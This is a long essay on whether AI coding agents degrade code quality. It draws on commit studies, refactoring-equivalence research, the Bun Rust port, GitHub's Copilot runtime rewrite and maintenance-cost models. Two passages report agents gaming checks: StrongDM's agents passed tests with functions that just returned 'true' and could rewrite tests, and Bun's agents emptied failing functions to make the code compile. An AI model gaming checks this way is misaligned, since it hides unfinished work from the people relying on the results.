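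He and his colleagues think that many developers tried Cursor enthusiastically, became frustrated and stopped using it. Projects still showed a gain in speed in months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings. The researchers could not observe use directly, so they inferred adoption from a settings file in the repository. Some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools, and the data ends in August 2025. Agents in late 2026 are far more capable and can produce much more code, which could increase both the gain in speed and the growth in complexity.

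### Faults that stay in the code

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, examined individual commits instead of whole projects. They collected 302,579 commits marked with an AI assistant's name from 6,299 GitHub repositories. They ran automatic checkers on the code before and after each commit, then looked for the same problems in the latest version of the project.

The most common problem was error handling that catches everything. In a project called ArchiveBox, Claude Code wrote this to load a file of saved information:

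```python
try:
    with open(json_path) as f:
        data = json.load(f)
except:
    pass
```

If the file is damaged, the program carries on without the data and reports nothing. Anyone who later investigates the missing data has no error message to start from. In this case, the project fixed the code within hours.

About 9 percent of the commits introduced at least one problem, and those that did introduced an average of 17.5. Roughly nine in ten problems were code smells, and the rest were likely bugs or security weaknesses. In the latest versions, 22.7 percent of the problems were still there. The share was almost the same for problems more than nine months old (22.8 percent) as for those less than three months old (21.3 percent). If projects had been steadily fixing old problems, a smaller share of the older ones should have remained. People may fix what they notice soon after a commit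 and leave the rest, although the older commits also came from different tools and projects.

The same commits also fixed 439,817 code smells and introduced 432,748, so by this count the AI assistants left the code very slightly tidier. But they introduced more bugs than they fixed, and about 1.5 security weaknesses for each one they fixed.

Liu and colleagues could not reliably identify commits that people had written without AI, so they had no human comparison. People leave code smells behind too, so we can't conclude from the 22.7 percent figure that AI code ages worse. In a manual check of 99 reported problems, about one in seven was a false alarm. The checkers also can't detect the faults that did the most damage in k10s, such as a structure that holds the state of every view. The balance in favour of tidiness therefore applies only to small, local faults, such as unused variables.

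Companies that sell development tools have published their own figures, which are weaker evidence than any of these studies. GitClear, which sells software for analysing code, argued in a 2024 report that data from 2023 suggested "downward pressure on code quality". A year-to-year trend can't separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed. He et al. say their Cursor results challenge simple accounts like this one, because much of the rise in warnings came from code growing faster. Undo, which sells debugging software, has published a survey, but it records what people believe about their code, not what the code contains. Both companies also benefit if customers worry about the problem their products address.

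Borg works for CodeScene, which sells CodeHealth, but that commercial interest doesn't by itself make his results wrong. He and his colleagues published the design of the RecipeFinder experiment in advance, and the result they reported gives CodeScene's customers little reason to worry.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

The strongest evidence against serious harm comes from one medium-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Its lead researcher also led the Cursor study.

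The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so people were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. Unlike in the Cursor study, the gain kept growing as people used the tools for longer. Some of the gain may have had other causes, because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. The researchers' main estimate is that AI had raised a developer's output by 46 percent at the level of use in April 2026. Other methods they tried gave smaller average effects, including one of about 14 percent.

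The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly, when it should have risen if the extra code had been much worse. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same repository.

The cost appeared in review. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The company handled the rest with AI reviewers:

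| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A person's review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A person's approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| A review by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

Nearly all of the lost human review was review with comments. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and handled the extra work by approving more changes without comment.

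AI-written pull requests also took about 20 percent longer to merge after the first human review than other pull requests of similar size by the same author. They drew about 9 percent more comments but no more rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), however, cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds with AI code than with human code. The results may differ because reviewers at a company that pushes for more merged pull requests accept code that reviewers elsewhere would send back.

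Claude Code spending per developer rose about twentyfold, from $42 in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose to about 1.7 times their earlier number. The average pull request therefore cost more than ten times as much in AI use.

### Why reverts miss tangled code

Developers revert a change when it visibly goes wrong, usually soon after merging it. Tangled code can work for months. In the earlier shop example, the duplicated discount did no harm until the shop raised the discount and somebody missed the second copy. Even then, the repair is a new change to the invoice, and the pull request that created the duplicate stays in the history as a success. If anyone reverts anything, it will be the change that raised the discount, even though that change didn't create the duplicate.

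Reverting a commit also gets harder with time. Once other code depends on a god object, reverting the commit that introduced it would break that code, so a team will keep the object and work around it.

A low revert rate is therefore good evidence that the new code was not breaking things straight away, but weak evidence about how it is organised. He and his colleagues say that reverts and follow-up fixes miss many defects and don't measure maintainability. Problems that develop slowly also had little time to appear. AI-written pull requests became the large majority only after November 2025, so most of that code was less than six months old when the data ended.

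Two other results from the company could reflect hidden problems with code quality. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests overall. Without records of which bug each one fixed, the researchers can't tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones in AI code. Adopting AI also raised a developer's output by 44 percent in repositories created since 2022, but by only about 12 percent in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. AI may help less in code that has become tangled over the years. But the newer repositories also use more modern technology, and the researchers can't separate the two explanations.

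### From code written to software released

If programmers write so much more code, users might expect a similar increase in software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub as they adopted successive kinds of AI tools. They compared each developer with a similar one in the same week of the previous year, when fewer people used AI.

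Developers who had adopted every kind of AI coding tool, including agents that work unattended, made 180 percent more commits, worked on 50 percent more projects, and published 30 percent more releases. In four large app stores, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use of new apps did not increase.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which software needs both code and human work, such as reviewing changes and managing releases, and neither can easily replace the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where 0 would mean that extra code can't make up for missing human work at all. A simplified version with equal weights, which are invented here, shows what this implies:

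output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

With an elasticity of 0.25, the exponent is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. If code and human work both start at 1, output is 1. If code rises 180 percent, to 2.8, and human work stays the same, output rises only to about 1.24. Even with unlimited code, output can't rise above 1.26.

Tangled code could contribute to the gap between 180 and 30 percent, because it takes longer to review and fix. But the same gap would appear if the code were excellent and people were short of time to check it, or if agents split the same work into more commits. Release counts also don't measure how well a program is organised. k10s could have had a release every week while its main structure grew. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, which depend on what users see.

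### When nobody has read the code

Code review also spreads knowledge. A programmer who writes a function knows why it works that way, and a reviewer who asks about it learns some of the reasons. When an agent writes the function and another AI tool approves it, there may be no one who knows those reasons.

Pull requests are going without review more often, though how often depends on the project. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source development, reports that most pull requests it attributes to people working with AI closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 public repositories of organisations that develop AI. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for pull requests that did show signs of AI was typically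 8 percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. Among the contributors with the strongest signs of automation, the rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent.

Neither a missing review nor an approval shows whether anyone read the code, because the person who ran the agent may have read every line, and a reviewer may have approved the code without reading it.

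The loss matters when someone has to change or repair the program. The agent's currency function, for example, used an exchange rate of 1 for any currency missing from its table. A programmer who finds this default while investigating a wrong total can see what happens to an unknown currency, but not whether anyone intended it. The company may have once agreed to treat certain vouchers as dollars, in which case removing the default would break them, or the agent may have added it as a precaution and nobody noticed. If a colleague had written or questioned that line, the programmer could ask them. Otherwise, the programmer has to search for everything that relies on it or change it without knowing what will break.

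An agent can trace where the function is used, probably faster than a person could. But it can recover the reason for the default only if somebody wrote it down. With just the code, it can only guess why the default exists, and people may be slower to question a fluent guess than a missing explanation.

He and his colleagues cite the software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey, who calls these losses cognitive debt and intent debt. Like technical debt, they cause no trouble until someone needs the missing knowledge. They also happened before agents, because programmers have always left companies and taken the reasons for their decisions with them. Agents speed up the losses, because a team can now acquire a large program that none of its members ever understood.

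None of these studies measured the resulting burden. In the RecipeFinder experiment, people spent two or three hours extending code that a stranger had written with AI help, and the AI's involvement caused no noticeable trouble. But the application was small, and a person had supervised each solution. A large system whose code no one had read for a year would be a much harder test.

Tidy code doesn't prevent this loss, because people may not read it either. It mainly shortens the time they need to catch up, since very long functions and missing comments were among the things that slowed the developers Xia and colleagues observed.

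## Cleaning up or rewriting the code later

Some programmers now treat code as disposable, reasoning that a team can let it get messy if an agent can later tidy it in an afternoon or replace it in a fortnight. But the new code still has to do everything that people rely on the old code to do, and someone has to be able to check that it does.

### What it takes to check a refactoring

A refactoring should leave a program's behaviour unchanged, but even a small one can alter it by accident. Here is a function that finds the longest name in a list:

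```python
def longest(names):
    best = ""
    for name in names:
        if len(name) > len(best):
            best = name
    return best
```

An agent asked to simplify it might write this:

```python
def longest(names):
    return max(names, key=len)
```

Given "Ann" and "Robert", both functions return "Robert". Given an empty list, the original returns an empty string, but the short version stops with an error. The short version is better if no part of the program ever passes in an empty list; otherwise, the refactoring has introduced a crash. So to check a refactoring, we need to know which inputs can occur and which results matter, and we can't learn either from the function alone.

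Tests cover only a few inputs. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) used a more thorough method called differential fuzzing, which generates many inputs, runs the old and new code on each one, and compares the results. A refactoring passes only if every result matches. The old code supplies the right answers, so nobody has to write them down, but somebody still has to describe which inputs are valid. For these programs, GPT-4 had drafted the descriptions and people had checked them.

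Dristi and Dwyer asked six models to simplify or speed up short Python programs, and told them to return the code unchanged if they could not improve it safely. The researchers then ran each refactoring on 1,000 or 2,000 inputs. Of the 3,538 refactorings that compiled and finished in time, 933 (26 percent) changed the program's behaviour. The rate ranged from 19 percent for GPT-4o to 35 percent for Codestral. Simplifying code was no safer than speeding it up.

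The tests that came with the programs missed 202 of those 933 changes. If every refactoring that preserved a program's behavior passed its tests, about 7 percent of the refactorings that passed had changed what the program did. More tests didn't help much, since the tests missed as large a share of the changes in the set with about 21 tests per problem as in the set with three.

These models are old and could not run the code they wrote, so current agents probably do better. In the earlier experiment by Borg and colleagues, Claude Code broke only 4 to 5 percent of the programs it refactored, but their tests could also have missed some changes.

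### Five rounds of tidying

A team that relies on clean-up will do it more than once. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to make each of 230 Java files more readable, then repeated the request on each result, for five rounds in total. The files had 50 to 200 lines each and came from a teaching collection that already followed good practice.

The model did most of its rearranging at the start. It left 45 percent of the lines unchanged in the first round, 76 percent in the second and 92 percent in the fifth. But when the prompt stressed good names, the model kept renaming things in about a fifth of the lines, and sometimes switched back to a name it had dropped earlier. It produced fairly similar code from copies in which the researchers had scrambled the names or deleted the comments.

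The average file grew from 58 lines of code to 73, partly because the model split functions into smaller ones. It also removed almost all the comments inside functions. Some comments only repeat what the code does, but others explain why a programmer chose an odd-looking solution or which bug a line prevents. Deleting those comments makes the code tidier but harder to change safely.

Usable tests existed for 154 of the files. Across all versions, 1,070 of 59,489 test results (1.8 percent) were failures, and the pass rate fell by less than one percentage point per round. The failures typically involved edge cases such as empty input, as in the longest-name example.

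That 1.8 percent isn't directly comparable to Dristi and Dwyer's 26 percent, because the two figures count different things. Suppose 100 files have ten tests each, and refactoring breaks one test in each of 15 files. Then 1.5 percent of the tests fail, but 15 percent of the files behave differently. Part of the gap is probably real, because GPT-5.1 is much newer than most of the models in the other study. Even so, Peitek and colleagues relied on the files' existing tests, and such tests missed a fifth of the changes in the fuzzing study.

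### Untangling a whole program

A 200-line file is too small to contain a god object. dropbox_miner, the developer of k10s, tried to clean up a program that had one. Claude first explained the architecture and its problems well when asked, and dropbox_miner then tried three or four times to refactor the code. Each attempt broke things in ways that were harder to debug than the original problems, because many parts of the program depended on the god object without declaring it. Each attempt also used up the day's Claude allowance before the program was stable.

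This can happen in the earlier toy program, where all the views share one filter. Suppose someone has since added a line at the bottom of the screen that counts the rows matching the filter. An agent then makes the right repair by giving each view its own filter. The views now work, but the count still uses the old shared filter, which nothing sets any more, so it includes every row.

A commenter suggested writing tests of the working program before restructuring it, so that the agent could tell when it had broken something. The tests would have to check what appears on screen, because tests that rely on the god object's internals would stop working as soon as the agent took the object apart.

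Another programmer in the same discussion had an automatic check that listed every misplaced database query, and tried having an agent move them. The new queries looked right, but some no longer limited the number of results or sorted them. AI reviewers caught some of these faults, but the programmer could never be sure they had caught them all. The programmer went back to using a codemod, a small program that makes the same edit everywhere by fixed rules. An agent can write the codemod, and a person then checks one set of rules instead of hundreds of separate edits.

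In *Failing Faster*, the programmer Dave Thomas describes catching the problem much earlier. He had worked for about eight years on a program that draws pictures from written instructions. With Claude, he added new features very quickly for a week. In the second week they took longer, and sometimes fixing one feature broke another, and fixing that one broke the first again. He had been reviewing the changes all along, but when he stopped adding features and read through the code, he found duplication, local fixes for general problems and "many, many special cases". He then started refactoring.

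Thomas does not report how the refactoring went, but he says that in 18 hours over five evenings the code had reached a state that used to take a team 18 months. The 18 months is his recollection from years of advising troubled projects, so the comparison is rough. It still bears on the argument that code is now easy to repair. If agents create messes ten times faster and also clean them up ten times faster, a team still spends the same share of its time cleaning up.

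### Translating Bun in 11 days

Developers can also replace a tangled program instead of untangling it, but programmers have long advised against this. In 2000, the programmer Joel Spolsky called rewriting from scratch "the single worst strategic mistake that any software company can make" (quoted in Engineer's Codex, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, 2026).

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains how rewrites used to overrun. A team estimates that a rewrite will take nine months, but by then the old program has gained features that the new one also needs. The team may finish after 18 months, if it is lucky and can ban new features for the last two months. A rewrite that takes days mostly avoids this problem, because the old program has little time to change.

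*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from Zig to Rust. They translated all 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days in May 2026. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, had written it in Zig, which requires programmers to arrange for each piece of memory to be released when the program has finished with it. If they forget, the program uses more and more memory, and if it releases the same piece twice, it may crash. Rust releases memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many mistakes of this kind.

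He first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to express each common Zig pattern in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Other agents traced how long the program needs each piece of data and recorded this in a table. After a trial on three files, agents translated all 1,448. One agent wrote each translation, two others looked for bugs in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the translator's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Up to 64 agents ran at once.

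Sumner watched the process closely and changed the instructions when the results were bad. For example, when he told the agents to get everything to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty ones. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and within a few hours the agents had stopped doing both.

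Sumner could check the translation with Bun's existing tests, which worked on the Rust version because they were written in TypeScript and tested Bun from the outside. On one Linux system, the suite had 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million individual checks. He merged the new code only after all the tests passed on every platform.

Even so, 19 known regressions got through, all of which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Here is a simplified version of one, first in Zig and then in Rust:

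```zig
assert(graph.insertStale(file) == expected);
```

```rust
debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(file) == expected);
```

Both lines add a file to a list and check the result. The Zig line always adds the file. Rust leaves `debug_assert!` lines out of the version it builds for users, so the Rust line never adds the file there, although it worked in the programmers' own test version.

The result is good by most measures that users would notice. Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs and runs 2 to 5 percent faster in benchmarks. After building the same small project 2,000 times, the new version used 609 megabytes of memory, compared with 6,745 for the old one. Claude Code has run on it since June, and Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his own copy. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, so he has a reason to present the project as a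 success. But he also lists mistakes, and anyone can download the result and test it.

The port is much weaker evidence about tangled code. Sumner wanted the Rust to read like a direct translation, with the same architecture, so that his team could still maintain it. Agents did some tidying, but if Bun had contained a god object, the Rust version would probably contain one too. The port kept an old off-by-one error from the Zig code. About 4 percent of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't enforce all of its memory rules, and the team plans to reduce that share by refactoring.

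### GitHub's piece-by-piece replacement

GitHub's Copilot runtime is the harness behind its coding agents. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, describes moving it from TypeScript to Rust, mainly so that programs written in six languages could embed it.

| | Bun | Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 535,496 lines of Zig translated | More than 800,000 lines of Rust written |
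| Order of work | Everything at once | One component at a time |
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Cost of AI use | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Estimate without agents | Three engineers for a year | A whole team for a year or two |

The people who led the work made the estimates in the last row. The cost of AI use doesn't include their own time, which was about three weeks for Toub.

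InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that GitHub's team rewrote the runtime in 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review. A bridge let the remaining TypeScript work with the finished Rust. Engineer's Codex counts 135 releases during the work. The team could therefore find problems in one component before replacing the next. Sumner had rejected this gradual approach for Bun because it requires temporary code that people hope to delete later.

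GitHub announced that one engineer and a team of agents had done the work while retaining code quality. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, says "one engineer" is true only in a narrow sense, because colleagues reviewed the work and built the parts that connect the runtime to other languages. He also notes that no human read all 800,000 lines. In GitHub's benchmarks, the new runtime is 3 to 6 times faster as a separate program and 6 to 21 times faster inside another one. Those benchmarks don't measure how easy the code will be to change, and the code is too new for anyone to know.

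Companies are also more likely to write about rewrites that worked. The two cases show that agents can replace large programs quickly, but they don't show how often such attempts fail.

### When the old code is the only record

Both projects started from a working original and had automatic tests and expert supervision, so we can't tell how much each of the three contributed.

Cloudflare's rebuild of Next.js, a popular framework for websites, had a different starting point. For 18 months, according to Forrester's *When The Agents Take The Keyboard*, people had used an awkward workaround to run Next.js on Cloudflare's network. One engineer then used agents to write a replacement in about a week, for about $1,100. The replacement covered 94 percent of the functions that Next.js offers to programmers, according to sysdesign-wiki's *AI-assisted codebase rewrite*, which summarises Cloudflare's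 account. Cloudflare listed four conditions that had made this possible, including a well-specified target, and wrote, "Take any one of them away and this doesn't work nearly as well."

A lot of software has no such specification. In *What's in a codebase?*, Brian Kihoon Lee calls the existing code "the most faithful spec of the product", because it is what users and engineers deal with every day. For example, a company's vouchers might depend on the default rate in the earlier currency function, though nobody has written this down. An agent that rewrote the program from a description would leave the default out, and tests that use only ordinary currencies would still pass. Translating the code line by line would keep the default, along with any defaults that were mistakes.

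This is why researchers and engineers can disagree about how much the same technology changes. In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, software engineering researcher Arie van Deursen discusses a Microsoft job advertisement that set a goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". He calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise a system of several million lines within months, and worries that boards in government and finance would love to believe it. Sumner's port went faster than the advertised rate, but he had written the first version of Bun himself and had 60,000 tests. An old payroll system may have few tests and nobody left who remembers how it works.

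A team can create some of the missing record by running the old program and comparing the results, as in differential fuzzing:

```python
for order in sample_orders:
    assert new_invoice(order) == old_invoice(order)
```

This test only covers orders that someone thought to include or a tool generated. It is also harder to run on a program that sends emails or moves money, because nobody wants to do either thousands of times as a test. And it treats everything the old program does as correct. In the earlier shop example, the old program bills 180 for an order that should cost 170. If the new program bills 170, the test fails, and someone who knows what the shop intended has to decide which figure is right.

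Tangled code requires more of these decisions. If five copies of a rule differ slightly, someone has to work out which differences are deliberate before an agent can merge the copies. Tangled code also rules out GitHub's gradual approach, which needs components that a team can replace separately. k10s had no such components because it used one structure for every view.

Before any agent writes code for the Rust version of k10s, dropbox_miner is deciding by hand what the parts will be and which part owns which data. dropbox_miner does not yet know whether this design will still work well as the program grows. Starting again is easier for the developer of a personal project, who can decide what the program should do, than for a company whose customers depend on what its program already does.

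## Human taste or a cost that compounds

dropbox_miner is designing the new k10s by hand, on the bet that its structure will matter to whoever changes it next. A team at StrongDM, a company that makes security software, has made the opposite bet. Justin McCarthy, the company's chief technology officer, published the team's rules in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (2026). People must not write the code, and they must not review it either.

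### Code that nobody reads

If nobody reads the code, the team has to judge it only by what it does. McCarthy's agents first worked against ordinary tests, but they soon passed narrow ones by writing functions that simply returned "true". An agent can also rewrite a test in the repository. So the team now writes scenarios, which describe what a user does from start to finish, and often keeps them outside the repository. An AI model judges whether each run of a scenario would probably satisfy the user. If 970 of 1,000 runs would, the software scores 97 percent.

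There is a reasonable argument for working this way. If tangled code eventually makes scenarios fail or changes expensive, the team will notice, and if it never does, it is hard to say what was wrong with it. McCarthy says that early agents piled up errors, including repeated code, until a program collapsed, but that long runs of agent work began to compound correctness instead after a Claude release in October 2024. He gives no defect rates or cost per change, so outsiders can't check this.

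Joseph Ruscio, a former startup founder, expects much of the industry to follow. In Heavybit's *Write-Only Code*, he argues that agents will soon produce more code than people have time to read, so a growing share of the code in large business systems will never have a human reader. He compares this to servers, which engineers used to name and look after one by one and now replace when anything goes wrong. He thinks someone must still answer for failures, and suggests that teams track how much of their code people have read, say 50,000 lines in a million, and work to lower that share safely while people keep reading the most critical parts.

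### Whether source code is the new assembly code

People who defend unread code often compare it to assembly language, the low-level text that stands for a processor's instructions. In *Coding agents as the new compilers* (2026), the blogger Anil Dash recalls knowing programmers who at first checked the assembly code their tools produced, then gradually stopped because trusting the tools saved so much work. A few experts still tune assembly by hand, for example to get the most out of a games console. Dash thinks writing elegant Python may become a similar specialty.

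But programmers had a good reason to trust compilers. A programming language defines what each program means, and a compiler has to preserve that meaning. Two compilers may turn `price * 90 / 100 + shipping` into different instructions, but for a price of 200 and shipping of 10, both have to give 190. Compilers have bugs, and some languages leave odd cases undefined, but a programmer who gets 189 can look up the language's rules and see that the compiler is wrong.

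A prompt has no such rules behind it. Suppose someone asks an agent to give members 10 percent off their orders. Either of these lines would do that:

```python
total = price * 90 / 100 + shipping
total = (price + shipping) * 90 / 100
```

The first charges 190 and the second 189. Neither is a mistake, because the request didn't mention shipping. A post from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, *In the age of AI coding code quality still matters*, bases much of its argument on the same point, that natural language is ambiguous and code is where people's intentions become exact.

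A more consistent model wouldn't solve the problem. Even if it always produced the same program from the same prompt, the prompt still wouldn't specify how to handle shipping, and rewording an unrelated sentence could change what the program does about it. *Prediction*, a post that expects people to rarely read or write source code, just as they rarely read or write assembly now, acknowledges that a description and a model define a range of possible programs. It proposes making the description precise enough that nearly all of those programs are correct.

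That is a demanding standard. If a description leaves 40 choices open and the model makes the intended choice 99 percent of the time, it gets all 40 right in only about 67 percent of attempts (0.99^40). The author can settle more choices in advance, but a description that settles all of them starts to look like a program. Many choices don't matter to anyone, though, and tests can settle many of the rest.

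A bigger problem with the comparison is that assembly code is hardly ever the starting point for the next change. When a requirement changes, programmers edit the source and recompile it, which replaces the old assembly code and any mess in it. Coding agents normally edit the code that earlier agents left behind, so the output of one request is where the next one starts.

If a team kept only the description and generated the whole program again for every change, a release that was supposed to add a payment method might also change customers' shipping discount. Even in the Bun port, where the old Zig code defined what every line should do, 19 regressions got through.

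People have predicted the end of source code before. Thoughtworks' *Is a codeless future an illusion?* lists COBOL (which was supposed to let executives write software), the "fourth-generation" languages of the 1980s, and tools meant to turn diagrams into programs. These failures are only weak evidence about coding agents, which can already write large programs in ordinary programming languages.

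### Mess at machine speed

Willison (2026) takes Mario Zechner's criticism of agents seriously partly because Zechner created the Pi agent framework. In *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down* (2026), Zechner agrees that a useless function or a duplicated rule does little harm by itself, and that people write them too. But a person can only write so much bad code in a day and learns from mistakes, and somebody usually fixes the code when it becomes painful to work with.

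A group of agents working without review has none of these limits. They feel no pain, and they can write 20,000 lines in a few hours and repeat the same mistake indefinitely. The people in charge discover the problems late, when a feature no longer fits or a release deletes someone's data. Zechner says two people with agents can produce code in weeks that is as complex as what big companies take years to produce.

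He also doubts that agents can get a team out of this. To repair a program, an agent must first find all the code that needs changing, and in Zechner's experience it finds a smaller share as the program grows. It misses an existing function and writes another one, which makes the next search harder. Here he disagrees most directly with McCarthy, who says that long runs of agent work now improve a program. Zechner, writing 17 months after the Claude release that McCarthy credits, says they still make it worse.

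Zechner calls his evidence anecdotal. SlopCodeBench supports his point about duplication, which grew as agents extended their own programs. But CodeThread and SWE-Maintain traced much of the next agent's trouble to changed behaviour and inherited bugs instead of untidy code. Zechner doesn't object to using agents for side projects. For software that matters, he recommends writing the architecture by hand and generating no more code in a day than the team can review.

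Unmesh Joshi of Thoughtworks gives a different reason to care about structure in *What Is Code?* (2026). He describes code as both a set of instructions and a conceptual model of its subject, such as orders, shipments and payments in a shop. Language models were trained on millions of programs that use words like "repository" and "transaction", so a clear name in the code lets a model draw on much of what it learned from them. If a project uses three words for the same thing, the model has to guess whether they mean the same thing. Joshi has repeatedly seen models do well in well-designed code, even with less careful prompts, but he reports no measurements.

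Developers who stop writing code by hand can still care about its structure. As of June 2026, Boris Cherny of Anthropic had not written any code by hand for eight months, according to Lichtenberg's *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code’* (2026). Three months later, in a statement Willison reproduces, Cherny said that production code written by Claude should meet a higher standard than code written by people. He said Anthropic's checks include automatic refactoring and daily tests that use unusual input to find bugs. Without such checks, he said, "you can end up with a mess that is hard to maintain".

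### Limits that nobody has mapped

Mark Seemann based his book *Code That Fits in Your Head* on the idea that good code suits the limits of human thinking. In his 2026 blog post *Does code quality still matter*, he reasons that if people no longer read or write code, rules designed for human minds lose their purpose. He doesn't know what would replace them.

Seemann imagines a programming language that only AI models use. It would still offer choices, since even in the instructions a processor runs, a program can reuse one storage slot for two values or give each its own. Some choices would probably make later changes harder, so AI models could have a form of technical debt too. But it might look nothing like ours, and human advice about short functions might not help. AI models might learn to avoid this debt within a few years, or they might fail to and leave a problem that people can't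 understand well enough to fix.

A reader objected that nobody has the training data for such a language. Seemann replied that the same uncertainty applies if models keep writing Python. He argued that duplication is bad because a person can't search a whole program for every copy of a rule. If an agent can reliably find all the copies and change them together, duplication may not matter, and rules against it might even hold the agent back. He called this mostly idle speculation.

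Seemann may go too far when he reduces code quality to human thinking. The number of modules a change affects is a fact about the design, as Parnas's example showed. He could fairly answer that this number matters only because edits take effort and sometimes go wrong. But then the argument depends on how much effort agents' edits take and how often they fail, which researchers can measure.

### Complexity at a discount

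In a Hacker News discussion of the Cursor adoption study, a programmer called rfw300 suggested that agents make code more complex but also "massively reduce the cost" of that complexity. When a module becomes too tangled to follow, rfw300 asks Claude to explain it or write scripts that show what it does. If that fails, Claude can replace the module in a fraction of the time it used to take. rfw300 still thinks complexity is bad, but much easier to deal with than before.

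The developer Laurie Voss goes further in a passage that Willison quotes. Voss writes that the cost of writing code has collapsed and that the cost of reviewing, fixing and operating it is following, but acknowledges that the second claim is an assumption.

Others in the discussion were less optimistic. One had seen projects reach a point where an agent couldn't remove complexity without breaking something else. Another remembered that code editors had made tangled code easier to navigate, which removed a natural barrier to writing it. If agents have the same effect, making complexity easier to handle will lead to more of it.

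Some evidence also suggests that agents add complexity more easily than they remove it. *What is the quality of software that AI writes?* describes a session in which an agent took half an hour to write a few hundred lines, then four hours of prompting to shorten and simplify them. The model was recent (GPT 5.5 or 5.6), but this is only one session. At that rate, an agent could speed up writing code tenfold while barely speeding up the work of tidying it.

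### A model of upkeep

In *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs*, James Shore, a consultant who specialised in late-stage startups, assumes that each month spent writing code leads to 10 days of maintenance in the following year and 5 days in every year after that. Maintenance means fixing bugs, cleaning up code, and updating the outside code that a program relies on. In his spreadsheet, a team spends more than half its time on maintenance after 31 months.

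Shore then introduces an AI tool in the project's third year. If the tool doubles the team's output and also doubles the maintenance each piece of code needs, the team is back to its old pace after five months. If each piece needs the same maintenance as before, the gain lasts 19 months. Giving up the tool doesn't undo the damage, because the code it wrote still needs maintenance.

A simpler version of Shore's model makes the whole dispute easier to see. It is an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Let F be the amount of software a team has built, where one unit is what the team could write by hand in a month with nothing to maintain. Let g be the number of units it can build in a month if it does nothing else, and c the share of its time that one unit needs in upkeep every month. Upkeep then takes a share cF of the team's time, and the rest goes into new work:

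dF/dt = g(1 − cF)

With c = 0.02, about Shore's 5 days a year, 10 units take up 20 percent of the team's time. Fifty units take up all of it, and the team can't build anything more. This limit, 1/c, doesn't depend on g, so a team that builds faster reaches the same limit sooner.

The pace of new work at time t is g·e^(−gct), which falls to half its starting value after 0.693/(gc) months:

| Case | g | c | Pace halves after | Ceiling |
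|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 1 | 0.02 | 35 months | 50 units |
| Agents build 5 times faster | 5 | 0.02 | 7 months | 50 units |
| They also make upkeep 5 times cheaper | 5 | 0.004 | 35 months | 250 units |
| Mess then doubles upkeep | 5 | 0.008 | 17 months | 125 units |
| Agents build 5 times faster, mess doubles upkeep, and nothing makes it cheaper | 5 | 0.04 | 3.5 months | 25 units |

A team can slow down because it has built more software to maintain. In the second row, the team with agents slows to the pace of the team working by hand after about 20 months, but by then it has 43 units of software and the other team has 17. Shore plots the pace of work rather than the total, which makes this case look worse than it is. The worrying case is the last row, where the team working by hand has more software in total after about 35 months and the gap keeps growing.

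So the result depends on whether messy code adds upkeep faster than agents reduce it. Shore sets a stricter condition, that upkeep must fall in proportion to the gain in speed. A team that builds five times faster would need code that takes a fifth as much work to maintain. The fourth row doesn't meet this condition, because the pace halves after 17 months instead of 35. But its ceiling is two and a half times as high as for work by hand, so rfw300 could be right even if Shore's condition isn't met.

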